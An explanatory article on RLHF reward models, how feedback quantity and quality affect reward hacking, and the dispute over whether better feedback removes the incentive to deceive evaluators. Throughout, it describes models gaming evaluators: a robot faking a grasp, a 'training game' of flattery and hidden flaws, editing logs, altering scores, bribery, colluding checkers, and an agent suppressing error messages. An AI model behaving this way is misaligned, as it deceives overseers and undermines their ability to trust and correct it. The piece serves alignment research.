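# Quality and quantity of human feedback for training reward models, and the incentive to game it

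## From human judgements to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model when nobody can write down a formula for the behaviour they want. People compare samples of the model's output and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and the first model is then trained to produce output that the reward model scores highly. Researchers first used the method at scale on simulated robots and video games, and later on the language models behind chatbots.

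OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the method, describes an early simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The evaluators, meaning the people who judge the outputs, watched through a camera. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. More judgements from the same camera would not have helped, since every new evaluator would have seen the same apparent grasp. OpenAI instead added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could estimate depth.

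### How the training works

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran three processes at once. The policy, the model being trained, acted in a simulated world. People watched pairs of clips of it, each a second or two long, and marked which was better. A learning algorithm fitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far, while the policy kept training against the latest version. Contractors took three to five seconds on average per comparison. A simulated robot learned to do backflips, which are easy to recognise but awkward to specify, from about 900 comparisons that took under an hour of human time. The team asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

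The same procedure is used to train language models, with text in place of clips. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, into InstructGPT. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate sample answers written by contractors, then collected human comparisons.

The first step is to collect preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a record of which one an evaluator judged better. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 training prompts. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a model can still learn from a comparison when both responses are wrong.

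Next, the developers fit the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, r. The fit rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired contests into a ranking. It makes the probability that an evaluator prefers response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which gives 50% when the scores are equal. For a known preference, inverting the formula gives the score difference as the logarithm of the odds. If 80% of evaluators prefer A, the odds are four to one and the difference is ln 4, about 1.39. At 90%, it is ln 9, about 2.20. Chess ratings use the same principle to convert the gap between two players' ratings into the chance that one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the evaluators'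 actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula treats disagreement between evaluators as a sign that two responses are close in value. An 80/20 split produces the same reward difference of 1.39 whether everyone finds A only somewhat better or A is plainly better and some evaluators clicked carelessly. Christiano and colleagues made a small allowance for careless answers by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people occasionally make mistakes even when one option is much better.

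In the last step the policy trains against the reward model. It writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this would carry the policy far from any text the reward model has seen. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy departs from its starting point:

reward = r(response) − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

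The number β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model. The ideal solution to this problem has an exact form, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses to trace how errors spread. In that solution, a score difference d between two responses multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by exp(d/β). With a difference of 1.39, the odds go up fourfold when β is 1 and about a millionfold when β is 0.1. Real training falls short of the ideal, but a policy can still turn a four-to-one preference among evaluators into nearly constant behaviour, whether the evaluators were right or wrong.

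The method works very well by its own measure. Evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to human values in general.

### Three rewards and the gaps between them

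Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities that people often confuse. The true reward is what the developers want the policy to achieve, such as a correct answer or a program that works. Establishing it can take experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for training at scale. Human approval is what evaluators judge good given their limited time, knowledge and attention. The training reward is the score used in training, usually the reward model's prediction of human approval. Training can therefore go wrong if the training reward departs from human approval or if human approval departs from the true reward.

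When training reward and human approval diverge, the reward model has failed to predict human judgements. Christiano and colleagues produced a clear example with the video game Pong. A program with access to the game's real score supplied the comparisons, so every judgement was correct. But in one version of the experiment, all the comparisons came from the start of training, so the reward model had too few from the stage the policy later reached. It picked up only part of the goal, and the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, which led to endless repeating volleys.

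More data does narrow this gap, but slowly. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons of summaries and found that each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1%. Their larger reward model, trained on all the data, came close to the accuracy of a single person, but it still made some mistakes more often than its evaluators did. For example, when someone improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred the better version 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of familiar evaluators 72.4% of the time, and those evaluators agreed with one another at almost the same rate (72.6%). On ordinary responses, then, little of this gap was left to close. But the policy's responses stop being ordinary as training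 goes on, and Pong shows why new comparisons have to keep up with the policy.

The robot hand is an example of the gap between human approval and true reward. Even a perfect reward model, fitted to unlimited judgements from that camera, would have given the empty hand the highest score. Only better judgements can narrow this gap, which also appeared early in work on language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained summarisers on 60,000 comparisons and got what they called "smart copiers", models that mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Evaluators preferred the results to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some evaluators were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. They also recognised that asking the same pool of evaluators whether the model had improved could show that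 it fitted the evaluators' judgements, but not that those judgements captured what the researchers cared about.

Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries a year later and put much of their effort into the evaluators. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. The evaluators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. They also made other changes, including using larger models, so better judging doesn't explain all of the improvement in the summaries.

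Developers sometimes knowingly collect judgements that don't match their own priorities. When collecting training data for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, they asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the researchers really cared about.

Reward hacking is when a policy exploits either gap, raising the training reward in ways that do not raise, or that lower, the true reward. The policy need not intend this. Training made the hand's position in front of the camera more frequent because it scored well. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. The definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024)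 starts from why people choose the stand-in, which is that it tracks the true reward over the behaviour the model shows before training. Training can then break that correlation. This definition fits RLHF rather well, and it explains how a reward model can pass every test on old responses and still fail later, a pattern researchers call overoptimization.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

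Whether more judgements help depends on the kind of mistake evaluators make. Social scientists who label texts have the same problem, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which vary unpredictably from item to item and push the labels in no consistent direction, from systematic errors, which depart from the target in a consistent, predictable way.

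Suppose evaluators choose independently between a right answer and a wrong one, and each picks the right one 80% of the time. The other 20% are slips. The right answer wins a majority of ten votes (six or more) about 97% of the time, and a majority of 25 votes more than 99.9% of the time. If the wrong answer is instead confident and fluent enough to fool 80% of evaluators, a single vote is right 20% of the time. The right answer then wins a majority of ten votes less than 1% of the time and a majority of 25 about 0.04% of the time, so adding evaluators makes the wrong verdict more likely.

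A reward model favours the same answer as a majority vote would, although it doesn't count majorities. Its scores settle on a difference of 1.39, in favour of the right answer in the first case and the wrong answer in the second. Extra votes only make the estimate of that difference more precise.

Agreement between evaluators, the usual quality check, cannot distinguish good judgement from a common weakness. Two evaluators who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2), and so do two who are each fooled 80% of the time. An agreement rate like InstructGPT's 72.6% could therefore come from either.

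An average accuracy can hide the same problem. Suppose evaluators are right 95% of the time on four fifths of the pairs, but only 20% of the time on the remaining fifth, where a confident wrong answer appears. Their average accuracy is 80%, the same as that of evaluators who make only random slips. Ten votes per pair would raise the careless evaluators to 97% but leave the fooled ones at about 80%, because the easy pairs were nearly all right already and the hard ones get worse. Real data probably look more like the uneven case. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) treats errors in preference data as dependent on the item, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes fluent wrong answers in its list of common preference errors, and experimenters have measured several such biases in evaluators. A policy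 that earns reward for confident wrong answers will also write more of them, which increases the share of pairs that fool evaluators.

Even random errors cancel out only if evaluators make them independently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 evaluators in clusters of 200, where each cluster shares a vendor, a schedule and a stream of upsetting material. If judgements within a cluster correlate at just 0.1, the 1,000 evaluators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. They worry that strain shifts evaluators' preferences, for instance towards responses that offer immediate comfort. In one of their examples, a fifth of the judgements come from evaluators under strain, and those judgements tilt by 15 percentage points. An even split becomes 53 to 47, which gives a score difference of about 0.12. Even this small difference would lead the ideal policy, with β at 0.1,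 to multiply the odds of the favoured response by more than three. Hiring more people under the same conditions would not reduce the tilt. All these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are proposing a hypothesis, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF evaluators.

### Quantity, quality and richness

"Better feedback" can therefore mean three different things. Quantity is the number of judgements. Feedback quality is how closely the judgements match the true reward. Feedback richness is how much information each judgement gives beyond which response is better, such as a reason, a marked error, an edit, or separate verdicts on separate criteria.

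Developers pay for quantity and quality out of the same budget. Lambert puts the price of a smaller data contract at about $500,000. The data arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks, and Lambert expects buyers to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. More data does not always improve the model much. Ziegler and colleagues found that on simple style tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, a model trained on 5,000 comparisons performed within a few percentage points of one trained on 20,000.

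Richness is the least used of the three. A plain comparison carries at most one bit of information, and OpenAI counted the backflip's training data this way, as about 900 bits. Some developers let evaluators rate how strongly they prefer a response on a scale of up to eight points but, as Lambert notes, reduce the rating to a win or loss before training. Researchers have suggested asking for more since the method was introduced. In The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), a researcher suggested that people might give feedback in words or point to the part of the screen that showed the good behaviour. Stiennon and colleagues proposed having evaluators edit the outputs or explain their choices. Richer feedback need not be more accurate, though. An evaluator who saw the robot's grasp only through the camera could have praised it at length and still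 been wrong about whether it succeeded.

Human approval is also no longer the only source of reward. In mathematics and programming, developers can score a policy automatically, either with a program that compares its final answer with the known one or with unit tests, which run its code on chosen inputs and check the outputs. Other developers use AI models as judges, and the makers of the latest models have not made public how they divide the judging between people and AI. Fatigue and fluent prose do not affect automatic checks, but these checks are narrow. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a check on the final answer gives the same score to a sound derivation and to a guess with invented reasoning attached. The training reward from such a check does not depend on human approval, but it can still differ from the true reward wherever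 the developers wanted something that the check does not cover.

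## The dispute over whether better feedback removes the incentive

Ajeya Cotra's *Techniques for enhancing human feedback* (2021), a call for research proposals, first describes the risk of training a model on an automatic score such as a company's quarterly profit. A capable model trained to raise profit might steal, deceive whoever keeps the books, or capture the regulators. Cotra, a research analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, expected human evaluators to do better, because they can look at what the model did and penalise theft. But they can only penalise what they recognise, and a model might enter into financial contracts so convoluted that no evaluator notices they amount to theft. Evaluators could penalise whatever they don't understand, but the model would then be worth much less, and a competitor that trained on profit alone might win.

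Cotra asked how people could judge work that is beyond them, such as how someone who knows no economics could reward accurate explanations of economics, or how someone who speaks only English could reward a faithful translation. Cotra also asked how evaluators could give feedback to an agent when they can see only part of its surroundings, which is almost exactly the problem with the robot hand.

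Cotra suggested several remedies that go beyond collecting more judgements of the ordinary kind. A helper model could point out flaws and contradictions in another model's answer, or fetch relevant facts from the internet. Developers could split a hard judgement into smaller questions that evaluators can answer with confidence. Automatic checks could discard judgements that look unreliable and give more weight to those that look sound. Developers could also train a model on judgements people made after one minute, ten minutes and an hour of thought, then test whether its behaviour satisfied people who had thought for five hours. This last idea relies on the model extrapolating from hasty judgements to careful ones, while the others try to improve the judgements themselves.

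The call was part of a larger funding round, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, which offered up to $1 million per project. In the introduction, Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal distinguished four ways in which training on human feedback could fail. The feedback may be inadequate because the behaviour is too complex to evaluate. A model that has already picked up bad objectives may deceive its evaluators. A model may receive good feedback throughout training and still pursue the wrong objective in new situations. Or it may behave well during training so that developers deploy it. Open Philanthropy intended the research on better feedback to address the first of these. The later dispute was roughly about whether solving that problem would help with the other three.

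### Cotra's case that the incentive survives

The following year, Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures* that ordinary improvements would not be enough. She describes a hypothetical company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Alex first learns to predict text and video and to imitate people using computers. Magma then trains it by reinforcement learning on a huge range of tasks, from mathematics puzzles to business advice, with rewards based on human judgement and automatic scores.

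Cotra made three assumptions. The first is that Magma keeps building the most powerful model it can, even if that model could overpower humanity. The second is that more of the same training eventually produces such a model. The third is that Magma's safety effort is naive, meaning that it works hard to make Alex behave well in everyday situations but takes only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. Cotra considered the second assumption plausible. She adopted the other two, without claiming that they were true, to find out what would happen if nobody took special care. Given all three, she thought an AI takeover was more likely than not. Her argument about feedback comes earlier in the story, and someone can accept it without accepting that a takeover would follow.

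Cotra first argues that Alex, as a model that can do research on its own, would understand how Magma trains it and what its evaluators are like. It could learn from every rating what people notice, what they value and where they go wrong. Magma would also want Alex to do machine-learning research, which includes designing reward signals and the web pages where evaluators enter their scores. Cotra calls this kind of knowledge situational awareness, and compares Alex to a college student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect how they grade essays.

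Cotra's next premise is that Alex can sometimes get more reward by deceiving its evaluators. When Alex knows that they are wrong about something, it gets more reward for repeating their mistake than for correcting it. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get more reward by hiding or softening the discovery. She doubts that Magma's engineers would be free of similar errors. Most of the opportunities she describes are milder. Alex could make itself seem more hardworking than it is, or improve the parts of a supply chain that managers look at every day while letting the chain's resistance to rare crises decline. People constantly do such things to their bosses and customers, and Cotra doesn't think that this alone would endanger humanity.

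A model with this knowledge and these opportunities would get the most reward by what Cotra calls playing the training game. It would make its behaviour look as desirable as possible to the people in charge, and knowingly disregard their intentions whenever doing so increased its reward.

Cotra argues that if Magma hired better evaluators, Alex's incentive would shift to manipulating them. In the essay's *Appendices* she works through a scheme in which 6th graders rate how honestly Alex talks to 3rd graders, 9th graders rate how honestly it talks to 6th graders, and so on. Alex might not learn to expect a better-informed judge every time, because it would know that the series has to end. It could instead always behave as if it were being judged by the most careful and knowledgeable evaluator Magma can actually employ. This would rule out many deceptions, but not the ones that work on that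 evaluator.

Cotra finds similar limits in other standard remedies. Asking Alex to justify its actions works well in mathematics, where a proof settles whether a claim is true, but in economics or policy people often find bad arguments persuasive. Using many different kinds of evaluators would make Alex less sure who was evaluating it, so some biases might cancel out and it might manipulate people less, but some tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everyone. She also worries that a very varied training set would favour a model that works out how to get the most reward in each new situation, whereas a narrower one would let it rely on simple habits.

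Cotra's last step is to compare the rewards for honesty and for playing the training game. If the two strategies earn the same in ordinary situations, and deception earns an extra reward g in a fraction f of situations, then playing the training game earns f × g more on average. Better feedback can shrink f and g, but it can't make the product negative, because a model that plays the training game also behaves honestly whenever honesty earns the most reward. She concludes that honesty can earn as much only if training contains no situation in which Alex could tell that deception would earn more. Even then, the reward would not favour honesty.

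This comparison assumes that the model never misjudges an opportunity to deceive. Suppose a successful deception gains one unit of reward and a detected one loses nine. Deception then raises expected reward only if the model has more than a 90% chance of getting away with it, and a model that overestimates its chances could get less reward than an honest one. Developers can exploit this by setting traps and heavily penalizing models that fall for them. Cotra accepts that traps would make Alex more cautious. But a model doing original science would learn things that no person knows, and if it used that knowledge to find a security flaw, it could be fairly confident that nobody had planted the flaw as a trap.

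Cotra expected standard measures, including higher-quality feedback, to remove the great majority of everyday failures, such as prejudiced remarks, encouragement of self-harm or the accidental deletion of a whole codebase. She also listed stronger measures that might help more, such as training evaluators to resist manipulation and telling them to reward honest procedures rather than good results. She set aside advanced methods that would let human supervision reliably keep up with the model, because she saw no strong evidence yet that they were feasible. Her claim is therefore about ordinary human feedback with ordinary improvements. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in March 2023, she said she was less pessimistic than she had been at her most pessimistic, partly because she had found more research options that would really help.

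### Mistakes that a good predictor learns

Cotra's argument depends on a model that understands its evaluators. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related argument about the judgements themselves in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. He wrote that people's errors are regular and predictable. A reward model that also predicted these errors, including when people get fooled, would therefore fit the data better than one that captured only sound judgement, so training would push it towards the errors.

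Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons, gives the example of a program that labels videos. It could learn to recognise apples, or it could learn to predict what label a person would give. Either way, it would give the same labels on ordinary videos. But if a video showed only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labelled it an apple, a program that had learned to predict people's labels might well answer "apple".

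Neural networks can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than the most common wrong one. The errors cancel out because they are spread over many wrong labels, as independent mistakes would be. This doesn't show that a few biased ratings are harmless, because Yudkowsky was writing about mistakes that evaluators share, which don't cancel out in this way.

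Yudkowsky goes much further, saying that an AI that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised people's ratings would kill them. Current training is far from perfect maximisation, and developers penalise departures from the starting model partly to keep it that way. Critics add that a language model gets most of its abilities from imitating human text, and that human feedback then adjusts it only modestly. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that training on all that text also makes a model better at predicting how people go wrong. That point is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish how much harm a given set of errors would do, which depends on what the errors are and how strongly training drives the model to exploit them.

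### Whether rare opportunities matter

In an online discussion of Cotra's essay, a commenter objected that a model learns what people like long before it understands its own training, because working out what pleases evaluators isn't very complicated. By the time the model has situational awareness, the commenter argued, it already has habits that earn nearly all the available reward. Those habits would conflict with the reward only in very rare cases, such as operator error, so training would exert little pressure to replace them with a concern for reward itself. Developers could create such pressure by mistake, for instance if they sometimes told the model that today its job was to make people sad and then reversed the reward.

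Cotra disagreed about how rare the opportunities are. She thought that in basically every complex training episode, a model could do slightly better by being less than fully forthright, whether by telling evaluators what they want to hear or by covering up small flaws in its work. The commenter found this fairly convincing but asked whether the model would learn each trick as a separate habit or work the tricks out by reasoning about reward. A model with many separate habits of flattery has learned to exploit its evaluators, but it isn't playing the training game in Cotra's sense, which requires doing so knowingly.

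In the formula for the ideal policy, the incentive to game the reward model on a prompt doesn't depend on how often that prompt appears. A rare opportunity therefore changes the ideal policy's behaviour on that prompt as much as a common one would. Rarity matters in practice because training is finite and a policy can't learn directly from a response it never tries.

In the earlier case, the odds go up about a millionfold, so if the starting model would use a certain trick once in a million attempts, the ideal policy would use it about half the time. But a training run that sampled 100,000 responses to such prompts would have only about a 10% chance of finding the trick even once. Flattery is much easier to find, because it is common in human text and the starting model will often produce it unprompted.

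This fits Cotra's own account, which is more confident about some forms of gaming than others. In the *Appendices* she considered whether Alex might edit the record of its actions, alter the scores that evaluators enter or bribe an employee. She was unsure how often it would try such things during training. She called them more speculative than softer ways of playing on human biases, partly because a model that got caught could face a large penalty later. But she also noted that a successful attempt would immediately reinforce itself. Even a single, unlikely success could therefore matter a great deal.

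### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner questioned whether an agent that earns reward will come to want it. His 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets lots of reward and would reliably choose reward over completing its task if it could have only one. If the task were to eat pizza, such an agent would choose the reward over the pizza. Turner argued that training won't generally produce agents like this, because the training algorithm uses reward to adjust the network, strengthening whatever computation led to the rewarded action. An agent rewarded for eating pizza becomes more inclined to eat pizza, but it need not care about the reward.

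In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards it receives, without a separate model of the world to plan with. These methods include PPO, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. One critic replied that the restriction doesn't settle the matter, because a simple training algorithm can produce a network that plans internally and could plan to get reward.

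Turner's objection weakens the version of Cotra's story in which Alex seeks reward for its own sake. Cotra had allowed that Alex might well end up with a complicated set of motives, just as evolution selected people for reproductive success and they ended up wanting companionship, money and prestige. She still expected such a model to seek control, because it could better get whatever it wanted if people weren't adjusting its motives. This claim about what Alex would do after training needs more support than the observation that flattery earns reward.

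Even if Turner's objection is right, the incentive remains. A model can learn to flatter because flattery earned reward, without having any attitude to reward. Turner later made a similar distinction about reward hacking. When a model hard-codes the answers to its tests, it has found a solution the developers didn't intend, but this doesn't show that it values reward for its own sake.

His view does affect how useful better feedback is. If reward works by building habits, correcting the errors that come up often in training should prevent most bad habits, and a few missed cases may do little harm. On Cotra's account, a few missed cases give a model enough incentive to keep looking for more.

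### Whether evaluators can keep pace

Christiano and Jan Leike, another author of the 2017 paper, are associated with a more hopeful view, in which evaluators can judge a policy's work without matching its abilities, because judging is often easier than producing. A mathematician can check a proof that she couldn't have found, and someone who writes poor summaries can still tell which of two summaries is better. Evaluators can also use AI to help them, and that help should improve as the models do. Christiano has asked how an AI that makes plans would gain abilities that an AI supervising it lacks, if both learned from the same data. If supervision improves as fast as the policy does, Cotra's best available evaluator keeps getting better, so Alex can't learn that person's weaknesses once and for all.

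Debate and amplification are two proposals for putting this into practice. Both try to break a hard-to-judge claim into smaller claims repeatedly, until the questions are as easy as whether ice floats in water. Cotra's objections in the *Appendices* are mostly practical. As far as she knew, nobody had shown that a question such as whether an action is honest can be broken down that far. The one systematic experiment on debate she knew of, which used people in place of models, concluded that dishonest debaters often had a winning strategy. She also thought that acquiring knowledge might be much easier than explaining it to people, which would tempt developers to skip the explanations.

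Yudkowsky argues that people could not check the most important outputs, because a powerful AI considers options that people would never think of and its actions affect a world that people only partly understand. He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century. That person could study all of it and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the explanation depends on physics that nobody knew then. He also does not think developers could solve the problem by having advanced AIs check one another, since he expects the AIs to find ways to cooperate against the people relying on them.

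Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives some reason to doubt that such cooperation would be automatic. "Fitness-seeking" covers a family of motives, including a desire for reward and for success at the current task. A model that cares only about its current task has little to gain from helping another model deceive people for some later benefit. A checker with this motive might therefore be less likely to collude, although it would still have reasons to look good to the people checking it.

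Whether better feedback removes the incentive to game it depends largely on the task. A formal proof is clearly easier to check than to produce, but checking was clearly not enough for the thirteenth-century reader of the air conditioner's design. Most of the work that developers want from AI lies between these cases, and researchers can measure how much helper models improve people's judgement of it.

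### Three claims in one dispute

In a footnote to her essay, Cotra explained that by "incentivized" she meant only that playing the training game would earn more reward than the alternatives. She treated whether training would find that behaviour as a separate question, and believed that it would. A third question is whether the behaviour would carry over to new situations. People in the dispute often fail to separate these claims, although each needs different evidence.

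Researchers can test whether the incentive exists without training a policy, because it depends on the feedback. The incentive exists if evaluators rank some response that goes against the developers' intent above the best honest response. A good test would use questions with known answers, evaluators who don't know them, and a determined search for wrong answers that evaluators accept. Finding one would prove that the incentive exists on that task. To test whether better feedback removed it, researchers would have to repeat the search with the improved evaluators, who may reject the earlier wrong answers but accept new ones. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because a more capable searcher might succeed. Proofs about imperfect rewards can also show when some gap between the reward and the developers' intent must remain.

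Whether a policy learns the behaviour depends on the learning algorithm, the starting model and how many responses the policy tries. To find out, researchers have to train policies and check whether the true reward falls behind the training reward. They could test the objection about rare errors by varying the share of training prompts on which deception earns more reward. If the objection is right, exploitation should almost vanish once that share is small enough, even though deception would still earn more on the remaining prompts of this kind.

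In the *Appendices*, Cotra set a demanding test for people who think that training naturally favours honesty. They would have to show that a model has some ability, describe training that would reward the model for using it, and correctly predict what specific thing the model would do instead. For example, they might predict that a model that can recognise red, and is rewarded for approaching red objects, will learn to approach purple ones. She would change her mind if researchers could make many such predictions in different domains. But she thought she could learn little from experiments on the models of 2022, since they lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the training game. She compared relying on those models to aliens experimenting on mice to find out whether the humans on an approaching spaceship will be dangerous.

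Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which is more recent and draws on far more capable models, describes a fairly general tendency for models to try to look as if they have performed well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. It presents this as a speculative interpretation, based partly on its author's own use of the models. If the interpretation is correct, it supports the claim that training finds ways to exploit approval. It is weaker evidence that the models reason about reward, because a collection of learned habits could look much the same.

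Researchers need to test models in situations unlike their training to learn whether the behaviour generalises. A model that exploits its evaluators might have learned many local habits, a general aim of looking successful, or a longer-term goal that reward happens to serve, and all of these could produce the same behaviour during training. One test would be to tell the model that it now has new evaluators with different blind spots. A model with fixed habits would keep exploiting the old blind spots, while one that reasoned about approval would switch to the new ones. Even a quick switch wouldn't show that the model had long-term goals, since its aim might not extend beyond the current task.

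Redwood Research considers motives such as reward-seeking plausible because they are simple and work well throughout training. Its picture is milder than Cotra's, however, because it expects much of the risk to come from models that are only partly fitness-seeking and otherwise benign, and it notes that people could often easily give such models what they want. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes doing so. When a model does research that people can't closely follow, it may be able to get its reward without doing the research well, and so lose interest in the work. Developers might therefore satisfy the model's desire for reward in advance, in the hope that it would then attend to the research. This could help only with models that also have some inclination to do the work properly.

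No one can safely run the most important test, which would give a powerful model a real chance to take control. Cotra also pointed out that good results on safer tests could mislead. If developers train away bad behaviours until they stop finding any, the model may have learned to do what they want, or it may have learned to anticipate their tests.

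## What can be proved about imperfect feedback

If developers could collect unlimited comparisons and had a training algorithm that always found the highest-scoring policy, any remaining failures would have to come from the feedback. No experiment can reach these conditions, but several groups have assumed them in proofs and worked out which failures would persist.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

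Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed evaluators in the same position as the people who watched the robot hand. The policy acts and produces a full history of events, s. The evaluator sees only an observation of it, O(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief B about which histories could have produced that observation. If G(s) is the true total reward of a history, the evaluator values it at the average over everything they think might have happened:

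G_obs(s) = sum over possible histories s′ of B(s′ given O(s)) × G(s′)

Otherwise these evaluators are close to ideal. They want the right things, and they choose between two observations according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Lang and colleagues also assume that each history produces exactly one observation. With unlimited comparisons, an ordinary reward model then learns G_obs, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. So RLHF selects the policy with the highest average apparent reward, J_obs, whereas the developers wanted the one with the highest average true reward, J.

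A policy's overestimation error, E+, is the average amount by which its histories look better to the evaluator than they are, counting zero for those that don't. Its underestimation error, E−, is the average amount by which they look worse, counted the same way. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher E+ and a higher apparent reward, and overjustification if it has a lower E− and a lower true reward. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. In overjustification, the policy gives up something of value to correct a bad impression. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

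Their main theorem is that if RLHF selects a policy that is not truly optimal, and would not have selected the truly optimal one, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the optimal one. The proof is short. Apparent reward equals true reward plus overestimation minus underestimation:

J_obs = J + E+ − E−

The policy RLHF selects has higher apparent reward (J_obs) and lower true reward (J) than the optimal policy, so the gap between J_obs and J must be larger. That gap can grow only if E+ rises or E− falls. It is called deceptive inflation when E+ and apparent reward both rise, and overjustification when E− and true reward both fall.

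The theorem classifies failures but doesn't imply that one will happen. If human evaluators can learn everything that matters from the log, apparent and true reward are the same and RLHF selects the right policy.

### A failed installation and an empty log

Lang and colleagues consider an AI agent that installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics chips. The evaluator reads only the log. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also add a few characters to its command to discard any error messages. A failure hidden this way subtracts 6 instead of 5, because the evaluator dislikes concealment. Attempts to install CUDA succeed half the time.

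Sometimes the log shows that the agent installed the drivers but contains nothing about CUDA. Either the agent stopped there, which is worth 1, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the failure, which is worth −5. An evaluator who thinks these equally likely values the log at −2.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True reward | Apparent reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
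| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

An agent that logs its errors earns 11 half the time and −4 the other half, an average of 3.5, and the evaluator sees each outcome correctly. An agent that hides its errors earns 11 or −5 equally often, an average of 3, but the evaluator mistakes each −5 for a −2 and so puts the average at 4.5. RLHF therefore selects the agent that hides its errors, although it performs worse. More comparisons would make the 4.5 estimate more precise but would not correct the evaluator's mistake.

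A more suspicious evaluator would help. With these numbers, an agent no longer gains from hiding errors once the evaluator is more than 5/6 (about 83%) sure that silence conceals a failure. In general the threshold is 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for concealment. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents over a range of values, the behaviour switched exactly at the predicted threshold.

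But suspicion can also cause a failure. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The agent ought to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1, but the evaluator values the resulting log at −4.4. An open attempt at CUDA is worth −2.5 and the evaluator values it correctly, so RLHF selects it. This is overjustification, in which the agent accepts a worse expected outcome to produce a log that the evaluator can't misread. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion makes ordinary RLHF select stopping. A hidden attempt always looks better, because it produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success.

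An evaluator who trusts too much does similar damage. In a related example, the agent can install NumPy, a Python library, with a command that prints nothing when it succeeds. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means success values a log with no mention of NumPy at 5.5. Skipping the installation produces the same log, so the agent skips it and is rated 5.5 for an outcome that is really worth 1. If the evaluator is only 10% sure, the agent installs NumPy but turns on long messages that the evaluator would rather not read. Installing it without those messages would have been best in both cases.

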